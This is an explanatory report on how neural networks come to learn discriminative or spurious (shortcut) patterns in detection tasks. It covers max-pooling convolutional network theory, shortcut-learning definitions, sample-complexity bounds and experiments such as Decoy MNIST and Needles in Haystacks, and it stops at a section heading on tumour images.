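# Spurious and discriminative patterns: what determines which one a neural network learns in a detection task

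## What are discriminative and spurious patterns?

In a detection task, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) must decide whether an input contains a particular pattern, such as a tumour in a scan or a face in a photograph. The pattern whose presence defines the class is the discriminative pattern, which some papers call the core feature, signal feature or invariant feature. Inputs nearly always contain other patterns too, which are called spurious patterns.

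Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. A label gives an example's class but does not identify the part of the example that determines it. A network may therefore learn to respond to a spurious pattern and still give the right answer on almost every example people check. Detectors in real use, including some in hospitals, have failed in this way.

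### How a network learns to detect a pattern

Brutzkus and Globerson (2020), in *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks*, describe detection with a model simple enough for proofs. An image $x$ consists of $n$ patches, $x[1], \dots, x[n]$, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Every patch holds one pattern from a fixed set $o_1, \dots, o_l$. The patterns have length 1 and are orthogonal, so none even partly resembles another. Pattern $o_1$ appears once, at a random position, in every image of class $+1$ and never in class $-1$; the reverse holds for $o_2$. The other $n-1$ patches hold patterns drawn at random from $o_3, \dots, o_l$, in the same way for both classes.

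The network that has to tell the classes apart computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \, \max_j \, \sigma(w_i \cdot x[j]), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each $w_i$ is a convolutional filter, a list of $d$ numbers that the network compares with every patch. The comparison is a dot product (the sum of the pairwise products), which is large when the patch resembles the filter. The function $\sigma$ turns negative results into zero. Max-pooling, the "max" over $j$, then keeps only the best match in the image and discards its position. This suits detection because the pattern counts wherever it appears. The weight $a_i$ determines whether a match for filter $i$ raises or lowers the output, and a positive output means class $+1$.

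Two filters are enough to solve the task. The first has $w_1 = o_1$ and $a_1 = 1$, and the second has $w_2 = o_2$ and $a_2 = -1$. On an image of class $+1$, the first filter contributes 1 and the second 0, so the output is 1. On an image of class $-1$, the output is $-1$. The random picks in the other patches match neither filter, so they have no effect.

The filters start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For an example with label $y$, Brutzkus and Globerson use the loss $\log(1 + e^{-yN(x)})$. An output of 2 then gives a loss of about 0.13 if the label is $+1$ and about 2.13 if it is $-1$. At each step, gradient descent computes how the average loss would change if each weight moved a little, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent does the same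 with a small random batch of examples at a time. The loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they respond to different patterns.

The training distribution is the random process that generates the training examples, and the test distribution is the one that generates the examples used to evaluate the trained network. The two are usually the same, because developers shuffle one dataset and hold out part of it as a test set. When the network is in use, its inputs may come from a different distribution, and this difference is called a distribution shift.

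### A thousand images with a corner mark

Brutzkus and Globerson also built a version of their task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image contains four digits. The 3 and the 5 are the discriminative patterns, and all other digits are spurious.

A dataset could have 1,000 images of this kind, 500 with a 3 and 500 with a 5, each with a small light or dark mark added to the corner. In 950 of them, the mark matches the label, so it is light with a 3 and dark with a 5. In the other 50, the shades are swapped. The 950 are aligned examples, which many papers call the majority group. The 50 are counterexamples, also called the minority group or bias-conflicting examples.

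This report uses two terms from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) to describe patterns. Predictivity is how reliably a pattern indicates the training label. The mark's predictivity is 95%, since someone who saw only the marks would get 950 of the 1,000 labels right. Availability is how easily a network can extract the pattern from the input. The mark is probably more available than the 3, because it sits in one place and comes in two shades, while a 3 can appear in any of four positions and in varied handwriting.

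Unlike the mark, the remaining digits do not help predict the label. If the three other digits in each image are chosen at random from the eight available, about a third of the images with a 3 will contain a 7, and so will about a third of the images with a 5.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

The literature uses "spurious" for both the 7 and the corner mark. Brutzkus and Globerson use it for patterns like the 7, which are equally common in all classes, and in their closing discussion they call these irrelevant patterns. Work on shortcut learning uses it for patterns like the corner mark. For instance, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reserves "spurious" for simple patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no part in the function the network is supposed to learn. A shortcut pattern is one that is associated with one class in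 training but may not be when the network is used.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave "shortcut" its present meaning. It defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as the real world. Strictly, the shortcut is the rule ("light mark, so answer 3"), and the mark is the feature the rule uses. The paper's usual example is a network that recognises cows by the grass under them and fails to recognise one at the beach.

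Later papers use these terms loosely. Hermann and colleagues observe that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonymous in the literature, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to whatever a model learns easily. "Irrelevant" is no clearer, since *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses "irrelevant features" as another name for shortcut features. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Read literally, that definition describes the 7, although the survey is about patterns like the mark.

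Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so neither causes the other, but the correlation is steady enough that one would predict the other quite well. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word in this way. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang surveyed, 4% used it to mean that a correlation was not causal, 44% that it would not hold on new data, and 36% that it was not relevant to the task. Bell and Wang point out that relevance depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wanted to detect light marks, the mark would be the discriminative pattern and the 3 would be the shortcut.

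Formal definitions of these patterns disagree. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field still has no unified definition. They do separate the 7 from the mark, by calling a feature "noise" if its agreement across pairs of inputs has zero covariance with agreement of the labels. But they define a shortcut by how a trained model behaves. When pairs of inputs differ in one feature and match in another, the shortcut is the feature that misleads the model more. By that definition, the corner mark stops being a shortcut once a network ignores it. It is simpler to treat the shortcut pattern as a property of the data and to ask separately whether a given network relies on it.

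Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature through the data, as one that carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. This is perhaps too strict for the example above. If every 3 and 5 is legible, the digit already determines the label and the mark adds no information, so the mark would not count as spurious even though a network could still use it. The definition fits better when some digits are smudged and the mark helps predict the label.

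Mixing up the two meanings leads to mistakes about what researchers have proved. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that their network learns to pick out the discriminative pattern among spurious ones, but they assume that the spurious patterns are equally common in both classes. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that gradient descent ignores shortcuts like the corner mark. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that SGD prioritizes the spurious feature when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The two results don't contradict each other, because they are about different kinds of pattern.

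The confusion also leads to bad advice about data. In any finite sample, an irrelevant pattern will be slightly more common in one class by chance. Suppose 175 of the images with a 3 contain a 7, against 155 of those with a 5. The rule "if there is a 7, answer 3, otherwise 5" is then right on 52% of the training images. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. But the mark will still agree with the label in about 9,500 of 10,000 images collected from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that opportunities for shortcuts in real datasets rarely disappear as the data grow.

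### Why an ordinary test cannot tell the rules apart

Consider two networks trained on the 1,000 images. One has learned to use only the mark. The other uses only the digits and misreads one image in twenty. Their accuracy depends on how the mark behaves in the test images:

| Test images | Network that uses the mark | Network that uses the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training (mark agrees in 95%) | 95% | 95% |
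| Mark is random | 50% | 95% |
| Mark is reversed (agrees in 5%) | 5% | 95% |

A developer who tests on images held back from the original collection sees only the top row. Both networks score 95% there, so the developer can't tell which one they have. A score of 100% would rule out a network that uses only the mark, unless the mark agreed with the label in every image. The network that uses the mark gets all 50 counterexamples in each thousand images wrong, but the average score doesn't show this. To see it, someone has to know about the mark and score the counterexamples separately. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, which here is the counterexamples.

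The ordinary test still catches the rule about the 7, which falls from 52% to about 50% on fresh images. Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules don't fit the training data. Overfitted rules fit it but fail on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts pass both tests and fail only when the distribution changes, while the intended rule passes all three.

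Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer predicted shape. The training images could be classified by shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. It could still use a corner mark, because a filter can match the mark's pattern.

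The closest published experiment to the corner mark is Decoy MNIST, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each digit image. The square's shade corresponded exactly to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. On plain MNIST, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. With the squares, training accuracy rose to 99.6% but test accuracy fell to 55%. A network that used only the square would have scored about 10% in testing, because there are ten digits, so this one had evidently learned some mixture of the two rules. The pure cases in the table are therefore a simplification.

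A model that relies on a shortcut can score higher on an ordinary test than one that doesn't. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't affect which algorithm wins, but it does change many of the measurements the models take as input. A model given all the measurements relied on ones that stretching changes, and it explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems but 23% on stretched ones. A model given only the measurements that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both.

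Researchers who plant a shortcut therefore often build a second test set in which it no longer predicts the label. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, stamped a watermark on every training image of a 6. One of their test sets kept this arrangement, and the other had the watermark on 20% of images regardless of digit. Building the second set required knowing about the watermark, which is easy for researchers who added it themselves but much harder with data collected in the field. A network that answers "6" whenever it detects the watermark, never answers "6" without it, and reads all other unmarked digits correctly would make no mistakes on the first set. If a tenth of the images in the second set are sixes, the network would get about 26% of that set wrong, because 18% are other digits with a watermark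 and 8% are sixes without one.

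## How can a network find one telling pattern among many irrelevant ones?

Brutzkus and Globerson study a detection task in which all but one of the $n$ patterns in an image are irrelevant, like the 7 in the digit images. They prove that gradient descent still finds the discriminative pattern. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of a patch, not on the number of patches.

### The task and the training procedure

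There are $d$ possible patterns, the most that can be orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, and all except $o_1$ and $o_2$ are irrelevant. The network's output is $N(x) = \sum_i a_i z_i(x)$, where $z_i(x)$ is the response of filter $i$ to image $x$ after max-pooling. In their first experiment, Brutzkus and Globerson used $d = 20$, $n = 10$ and $k = 500$ filters. Nine of the ten patches in every image therefore each contain one of the 18 irrelevant patterns.

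The theorem covers a procedure that trains one layer at a time, which is simpler than the usual practice of training all the weights together. Each filter starts as a very short random vector, and each $a_i$ starts as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first stage uses half of the $m$ training examples and trains only the filters, in steps so small that the output stays between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The second stage freezes the filters and trains the weights $a_i$ on the other half. The second stage is therefore an ordinary logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss) on the numbers $z_1, \dots, z_k$, a method that mathematicians understand well.

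### Why capacity alone predicts failure

The classical way to estimate how many examples a learner needs is to measure how flexible its models are, usually by their Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. A method guaranteed only to fit its training data may need a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension before it does well on new data.

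Brutzkus and Globerson prove that these networks, with no limit on the number of filters, have a VC dimension of at least $2^{d/2-1}$ when $d = 2n$. This bound is 512 for $d = 20$ and more than 500 trillion for $d = 100$.

The 512 comes from a small construction. Each image has $o_1$ in one patch. The 18 irrelevant patterns form nine pairs, and each of the other nine patches holds one member of a different pair. Nine choices between two patterns give $2^9 = 512$ different images, all of class $+1$. Each image has a corresponding filter, the sum of the nine irrelevant patterns that the image lacks. The filter responds with 0 to its own image and with 1 to every other image, because every other image contains at least one of those nine patterns. A network with these 512 filters can produce any labelling of the 512 images with a suitable choice of the weights $a_i$.

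One of these networks classifies 256 of the images correctly and the other 256 wrongly. If the first 256 were the training data, the network would have zero training error, but it would have memorised combinations of irrelevant patterns without using $o_1$. Any explanation of why training avoids such networks must therefore involve gradient descent itself.

### Lucky filters

The proof starts with the random filters before any training. Call a filter lucky for class $+1$ if it meets two conditions. Its weight $a_i$ is $+1$, and among the $d-1$ patterns that can occur in an image of class $+1$, the one it matches best is $o_1$, with a positive dot product. Luck for class $-1$ is the same with $o_2$ and $a_i = -1$. By symmetry, the probability that a filter is lucky for a given class is

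$$\frac{1 - 2^{-(d-1)}}{2(d-1)},$$

which is about $1/38$ for $d = 20$. Among 500 filters, about 13 are therefore lucky for each class, and the remaining 474 or so are lucky for neither.

The theorem requires more than $8d^3$ filters, which is 64,000 here. With that many, the number of lucky filters for each class is between $k/4d$ and $k/d$, except with a probability of at most $4e^{-d}$, or less than one in a hundred million. The requirement is this large because it makes the proof easier. With only 500 filters, the chance of having no lucky filter for a given class is already below two in a million.

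Training then makes the lucky filters grow. Let $p_i(x)$ be the pattern in image $x$ that filter $i$ matches best. Max-pooling discards all other patches, so only this pattern affects the update:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{\eta\, a_i}{m_1} \sum_{x} y\, g(x)\, p_i(x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{yN(x)}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $m_1$ is the number of examples in the first stage, and the sum runs over the images to which the filter responds. The factor $g(x)$ is larger for images the network gets wrong. Since the outputs stay between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, $g(x)$ is always more than $1/3$.

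For a filter that is lucky for class $+1$, the best match in every image of that class is $o_1$, so each of these images adds a little of $o_1$ to the filter. Images of class $-1$ don't contain $o_1$, so their best match is some other pattern, which the update subtracts. With high probability, at least a third of the examples belong to class $+1$, so the dot product $w_i \cdot o_1$ grows by at least $\eta/9$ per step. The filter's match with every other pattern never rises above its tiny starting value, so $o_1$ remains the best match in the next step and the same argument applies again. After $t$ steps, $w_i \cdot o_1$ is at least $t\eta/9$.

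The proof bounds the responses of the other filters without tracking how those filters develop. One step can lengthen a filter by at most $\eta$, so after $t$ steps no filter's response exceeds $2\eta t$. Some unlucky filters may have grown on irrelevant patterns, but their responses are at most 18 times the guaranteed response of a lucky filter.

### A second layer with a large margin

After $T$ steps, the first stage ends and each image has become a list of $k$ filter responses. Consider a linear classifier that gives weight $c = 80d/(k\eta T)$ to every filter lucky for class $+1$, weight $-c$ to every filter lucky for class $-1$, and zero to the rest. On an image of class $+1$, at least $k/4d$ filters lucky for that class respond with at least $\eta T/10$ each, so together they add at least 2 to the output. The image lacks $o_2$, the pattern that filters lucky for class $-1$ detect. There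 are at most $k/d$ of these filters, and each responds with at most $\eta T/80$, so together they subtract at most 1. The output is therefore at least 1 on images of class $+1$ and, by symmetry, at most $-1$ on images of class $-1$, so the classifier separates the classes with a margin of 1.

Gradient descent doesn't have to find this particular classifier. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the shortest weight vector that separates them with margin 1. That vector is no longer than the one just described. A standard theorem then bounds the test error by a multiple of

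$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2 \cdot \max_x \lVert z(x) \rVert^2}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the vector of second-layer weights and $z(x)$ is the list of responses. The squared length of $v$ is at most $2 \cdot 80^2 d/(k\eta^2T^2)$, and that of $z(x)$ is at most $4k\eta^2T^2$. In the product, $k$, $\eta$ and $T$ all cancel. What remains is a test error of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

The sample complexity, meaning the number of examples needed to reach a given test error, is therefore proportional to $d$. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. Adding filters does not increase the number needed, because it makes the vector of responses longer but allows the second-layer weights to be smaller. This is why the network can generalize despite its huge VC dimension.

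The product above is $51{,}200\,d$, or about a million for $d = 20$, so the bound is uninformative until $m$ exceeds that. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error scales with $d$, $n$ and $k$, but its constants are too large to predict the error in an experiment of ordinary size.

### How pattern frequencies drive the growth

The update rule also shows what happens to a filter that starts out matching an irrelevant pattern. If its weight $a_i$ is $+1$, images of class $+1$ that contain the pattern strengthen the match, and images of class $-1$ that contain it weaken the match by about the same amount. For pattern $j$, let

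$$s_j = \frac{(\text{images of class } {+1} \text{ with pattern } j) - (\text{images of class } {-1} \text{ with pattern } j)}{\text{all images}}.$$

Early in training, $g(x)$ is close to $\tfrac12$, so the match grows by about $\tfrac12 \eta s_j$ per step as long as the pattern remains the filter's best match.

In the collection of 1,000 digit images, $s_j$ is 0.5 for the discriminative 3 and 0.02 for the 7, which occurs in 175 images of one class and 155 of the other. If digits were orthogonal patches, a detector for the 3 would grow 25 times as fast as one for the 7.

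Brutzkus and Globerson observed this relation in trained networks before they had the theorem. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Inductive Bias of a CNN for Orthogonal Patterns Distributions*, they trained the detectors with the second-layer weights fixed at $\pm 1$. The detectors ended up strong for patterns that occurred almost only in one class and weak for patterns that occurred about equally in both. They named this the Pattern Statistics Inductive Bias and proved that a method with this property needs at most order $d^2 \log d$ examples, but they could prove that SGD has the property only for a training set of two images. The later theorem needs no such assumption and improves the bound to order $d$.

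The same arithmetic suggests that a network could also learn shortcut patterns. The light corner mark occurs in 475 images with a 3 and 25 with a 5, so its $s_j$ is 0.45. If the mark were one of the orthogonal patterns, filters that started out matching it would grow 90% as fast as detectors for the 3.

The theorem does not rule out that the network relies on a shortcut. Its proof does not use the fact that irrelevant patterns are equally common in both classes, so lucky filters would still grow if one of the other patterns were a shortcut. But the theorem guarantees only a low error on test images from the training distribution, and it does not limit how much weight the second layer gives to filters that detect the shortcut.

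### The experiments

Brutzkus and Globerson compared their convolutional network with two alternatives that take the whole image as one long list of numbers. These were a fully connected network with one hidden layer and the same number of weights, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the separating linear classifier with the largest margin. They trained both layers of the convolutional network at once, as is standard, using the Adam optimiser, after checking that layer-by-layer training performed very similarly. Each experiment used 1,000 test images and five repetitions.

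In the first experiment, the 20 patterns were the rows of a random orthogonal matrix, and each image contained ten patterns. All three methods reached zero training error, but the convolutional network had the lowest test error. Matching the number of weights gives the fully connected network only about 52 hidden units, compared with 500 filters in the convolutional network, because each hidden unit has a weight for every one of the 200 input numbers. This makes the comparison fair by one standard, but it doesn't show how a much wider fully connected network would perform.

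The second experiment added a random vector of length up to 1 to every pattern, so the noise could be as long as the pattern. No linear classifier could separate the classes any more, and the SVM failed, as expected. The convolutional network still did well and beat the fully connected one, although the theorem doesn't cover noisy patterns.

Brutzkus and Globerson then varied $n$, the number of patterns per image, while keeping the noise. More irrelevant patterns clearly hurt the SVM and the fully connected network but only mildly affected the convolutional network. This experiment tests the theory most directly, because the bound for the convolutional network does not include $n$.

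The last experiment used the four-digit MNIST images. Handwritten digits are neither orthogonal nor identical from one image to the next. A convolutional network with 500 filters again did much better than the other two methods.

### The comparison with fully connected networks

Before running the experiments, Brutzkus and Globerson used an existing bound to predict that the other methods would do worse as $n$ grows. Fully connected networks of a certain type and the linear SVM need at most on the order of $\lVert w^* \rVert^2 R^2$ examples, where $w^*$ is any linear classifier that separates the classes with margin 1 and $R$ is the length of the longest input. An image consists of $n$ patterns of length 1, so $R^2 = n$.

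The other factor is also at least $n$. If two images differ only in patch $i$, where one has $o_1$ and the other $o_2$, the classifier must output at least 1 on the first and at most $-1$ on the second. Only its weights for patch $i$ can produce this difference, so they must have a length of at least 1. The same holds for every patch, because the discriminative pattern can appear anywhere. A linear classifier has no pooling, so it needs a separate detector for each position. The bound thus grows as $n^2$, while the convolutional bound stays at order $d$ for any $n$.

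This compares two upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and a fully connected network might need far fewer than its bound. Brutzkus and Globerson point out that proving a gap would require a lower bound for fully connected networks, which they leave to future work. With constants included, the SVM has the smaller bound for small images. The best separating classifier has $\lVert w^* \rVert^2 = 2n$, which gives $2n^2 = 200$ for the SVM with $n = 10$, against about a million for the convolutional network. The SVM's bound becomes the larger one only when $n$ exceeds about 700. These bounds therefore don't explain the convolutional network's advantage in the experiments at $n = 10$.

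### Proofs of an actual gap

A fully connected network with enough units can imitate any convolutional one, so a proof of a gap has to take the training method into account. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, do this with a symmetry argument. Suppose we apply the same rotation to every training and test input, so that each number becomes a mixture of the original ones. A fully connected network that starts from Gaussian random weights and trains with SGD will do exactly as well as before, averaged over its random starting weights. Because the rotation destroys the patches, such a network can't benefit from the division into patches, and every rotated version of the task is equally hard for it.

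They used this argument to construct a task on which fully connected networks need at least order $D^2$ examples, where $D$ is the input length, while a convolutional network can learn from a constant number. The label indicates which half of the input has the larger sum of squares, so the network doesn't need to detect a pattern.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, raise this objection and prove a gap between three types of network on a task much closer to detection. One of $n$ patches, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the pattern's sign is the label. Gaussian noise covers the whole image. A locally connected network processes one patch at a time, like a convolutional network, but learns a separate filter for each position.

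| Network | Examples needed (order) | With $n = 10$, $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most $n + d$ | 30 |
| Locally connected | at least $nd$, at most $n(n+d)$ | 200 to 300 |
| Fully connected | at least $n^2 d$ | 2,000 |

The figures leave out constants, logarithms and the noise variance, which multiplies all three rows. Lahoti and colleagues give a separate reason for each of the two extra factors of $n$ in the last row. The first arises because a fully connected network has no built-in information about which numbers belong to the same patch, and the second because it has to learn the pattern separately at each position. The locally connected network has only the second factor.

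In principle, this settles the question that Brutzkus and Globerson left open, though for a somewhat different task. The lower bound for fully connected networks applies to training methods with the rotation symmetry, which include SGD but not Adam. The upper bound for convolutional networks comes from a special two-step training procedure and an activation function that removes weak responses.

Fully connected networks can also fail because finding the pattern takes too much computation. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies strings of $b$ bits whose label depends only on about $\log b$ consecutive bits. A convolutional network of moderate size learns any such rule by gradient descent in a moderate number of steps. A fully connected network has difficulty when the label is the parity of those bits, meaning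 whether an odd or even number of them are $-1$. Its initialization does not depend on the order of the input bits, so learning the parity of neighbouring bits is as hard as learning the parity of bits scattered through the string. The initial gradient is then almost zero. With 100 bits and a parity of seven, the expected square of the gradient for each first-layer weight is below one billionth, which gives gradient descent almost no signal.

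Convolution helps when the telling pattern is local. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this on rows of MNIST digits, labelled by the parity of the three middle digits. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every row length tested. The fully connected network got worse as the rows grew, and at 19 digits it did no better than guessing. When the label instead depended on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did best on short rows, and all three networks did poorly on long ones.

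They conclude that locality explains the advantage and that weight sharing (using the same filter at every position) adds nothing on their task. Lahoti and colleagues find that weight sharing saves a factor of about $n$. The results differ because the tasks differ. In the first task, the deciding bits always occupy the same position, so applying the same filter elsewhere doesn't help. In a detection task, the pattern moves, and a filter that has learned it in one position can detect it in all the others.

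Convolutional networks also have an advantage on photographs. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) trained a two-layer convolutional network and a fully connected one of the same width on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with noise added to the labels. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional network's training loss stopped falling near the noise level. The paper attributes this difference to the simplicity of small patches. Three directions account for 90% of the variation among 3-by-3-pixel patches, compared with over 100 for whole images.

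### What later theory relaxed

The theorem's assumptions are far from real images. Each pattern is identical wherever it appears, is orthogonal to all the others, and fills exactly one patch, so no filter ever covers parts of two patterns. A single pattern defines each class, and the network has only one layer of filters. Brutzkus and Globerson list combinations of patterns, overlapping filters and deeper networks as open problems. Later work removed several of these assumptions but usually added others.

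One line of work replaces the irrelevant patterns with random noise. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the outcome then depends on the ratio of signal to noise. Above a threshold, a network that fits its training data perfectly also does well on new data, and below it the same training produces a poor classifier. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended this to the usual function $\sigma$, to noise that isn't orthogonal to the signal, and to training labels that are wrong with a small probability $p$. For a signal $\mu$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the test error comes close to $p$, the best possible, if

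$$m \lVert \mu \rVert^4 \ge C_1\, \sigma_p^4\, d$$

for some constant $C_1$. If the left side falls below a smaller multiple of $\sigma_p^4 d$, the error is at least $p + 0.1$. A signal twice as strong therefore needs only a sixteenth as many examples.

This result is more precise than an upper bound because it also covers when learning fails. But each image has just two patches, one with the signal and one with noise, so the result reveals little about searching among many. The network adds up its responses instead of taking the maximum, and its second layer stays fixed. The proof also needs the dimension $d$ to exceed the square of the number of examples, which is a million for 1,000 images. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) uses nearly the same two-patch model to study training with deliberately added label noise when the signal is weak. Other work studies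 how transformers find a few informative parts. For example, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) considers weak signals in long sequences.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Sänger (2024), in *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent*, drop the assumption that patterns are orthogonal. They use SGD to train all the weights of a deep network with overlapping filters together. They assume that the probability of class $+1$ is the maximum, over all parts of the image, of a smooth function that combines small regions into larger ones step by step. The gap between the classifier's error and the lowest possible error then shrinks with the number of training examples, $m$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the image. For sufficiently smooth functions, the rate is about $m^{-1/8}$, and it improves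 to about $m^{-1/4}$ when nearly every image clearly belongs to one class or the other. At the better rate, halving the gap takes about 16 times as many examples.

The proof requires an enormous network. The classifier combines many deep networks that run in parallel, and their number has to grow faster than $e^{2m^{1.5}}$, which is about $10^{868}$ for $m = 100$ examples. Training moves the weights inside each of these networks only a short distance from their random start, so the proof depends on some of the networks starting out close to a good detector. Brutzkus and Globerson's filters also depend on a lucky start, but here a whole deep network has to start out well, not just a single filter.

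## How many examples does it take to ignore irrelevant patterns?

The number of examples a network needs depends partly on how much more often irrelevant patterns, like the 7 in the digit images, appear by chance in one class than in another.

### Chance correlations

Suppose a training set has $m$ images, half in each class, and an irrelevant pattern appears in each image with probability $\tfrac12$. Its frequency among the $m/2$ images of one class then has a variance of $\tfrac14 \div \tfrac m2 = \tfrac1{2m}$. The classes vary independently, so the gap between their two frequencies has a standard deviation of

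$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m} + \frac{1}{2m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

The standard deviation of the gap is 10 percentage points for 100 images and 1 point for 10,000. The 7 in the digit example had a gap of 4 points (35% against 31%) in 1,000 images. For a pattern that occurs in a third of 1,000 images, the standard deviation is 3 points, so a gap of 4 is unremarkable.

Images contain many irrelevant patterns, and some will by chance appear more often in one class than in the other. Among 1,000 independent irrelevant patterns, the probability that at least one has a gap of more than three standard deviations between the classes is about 93%. The largest gap is typically about 34 percentage points with 100 images and 3.4 with 10,000. With 100 images, a rule based on the pattern with the largest gap would get about 67% of the training labels right, but only 50% of new ones.

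The largest gap grows slowly with the number of patterns $N$. With $m$ images, its average stays below $\sqrt{2\ln(2N)/m}$. About 6,100 images are enough to keep this average under 5 percentage points for 1,000 patterns, and about 11,600 are enough for a million.

The discriminative pattern has a gap of 100 points. A learner that separately checked each pattern in a ready-made list of 1,000 could identify it from about 20 images. The probability that any irrelevant pattern also separated those images perfectly would be about 0.2%.

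Neural networks need far more data than this, because they must build their detectors from pixels instead of choosing from a list of patterns, and because they can combine patterns. Suppose a network predicts the label by a vote of all $N$ irrelevant patterns, each weighted by its gap. Every training image contributed to those gaps, so the vote on that image is biased towards its own label. The vote is right on a fraction of about $\Phi(\sqrt{N/m})$ of the training images, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For 1,000 patterns, this is 99.9% with 100 training images, 84% with 1,000 and 62% with 10,000. On new images, the vote's accuracy is 50% however many training images there are. A network can thus memorise a small training set by combining many weak chance correlations.

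### A 3 among hundreds of other digits

*Needles in Haystacks* (Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues, 2019) measured how much clutter real networks can tolerate. The networks had to decide whether an image contained a handwritten 3. Half the images had exactly one 3 and the rest had none. The digits were always 28 by 28 pixels and lay at random positions on a canvas that ranged from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. As the canvas grew, the share of the image that the 3 occupied (the object-to-image ratio) fell from 19.1% to 0.075%, and the number of other digits rose from 2 to 400. The training labels did not include the position of the 3.

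Most of the networks were variants of ResNet-50, a standard deep convolutional network, and had about 23 million weights. With 11,276 training images, the best configuration reached reasonable test accuracy at ratios above about 0.3%. At smaller ratios, accuracy was poor or no better than guessing.

Pawlowski and colleagues then varied the training set from 1,400 to 22,552 images. More data improved accuracy, especially at small ratios, and the number of images needed to reach 70% or 85% accuracy rose rapidly as the ratio fell. They did not fit a formula to this growth. To build the largest training set, they had to reuse each 3, so it added new clutter but no new examples of the discriminative pattern.

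Three design choices mattered:

- **Pooling.** They compared max-pooling with averaging, a smooth approximation to the maximum, and attention, which computes a weighted average with learned weights. All four did about equally well at large ratios. At small ratios max-pooling was best.
- **Receptive field.** This is the size of the region that each of the network's local detectors covers. Regions of 33 by 33 or 177 by 177 pixels, which can contain a whole digit, clearly beat regions of 9 by 9.
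- **Network size.** Larger networks did better with about 11,000 images, and the benefit was greatest at small ratios. With about 3,000 images, extra size didn't help.

The last result may surprise readers who expect larger networks to memorise more clutter. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that a network needs capacity to learn what to ignore, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Some networks failed because they could not fit the training set, not because they overfit. With about 11,000 training images, the training accuracy of many configurations stayed close to 50% at small ratios. The same networks could memorise as many images of pure Gaussian noise. Digit clutter may be harder to memorise because the same shapes recur in every image. The networks fit small training sets easily. A low test score can therefore mean either that the network memorised its training images or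 that it failed to fit them. In the comparisons of pooling and receptive fields, Pawlowski and colleagues assigned chance accuracy to configurations that failed to fit.

### Tumours in tissue images

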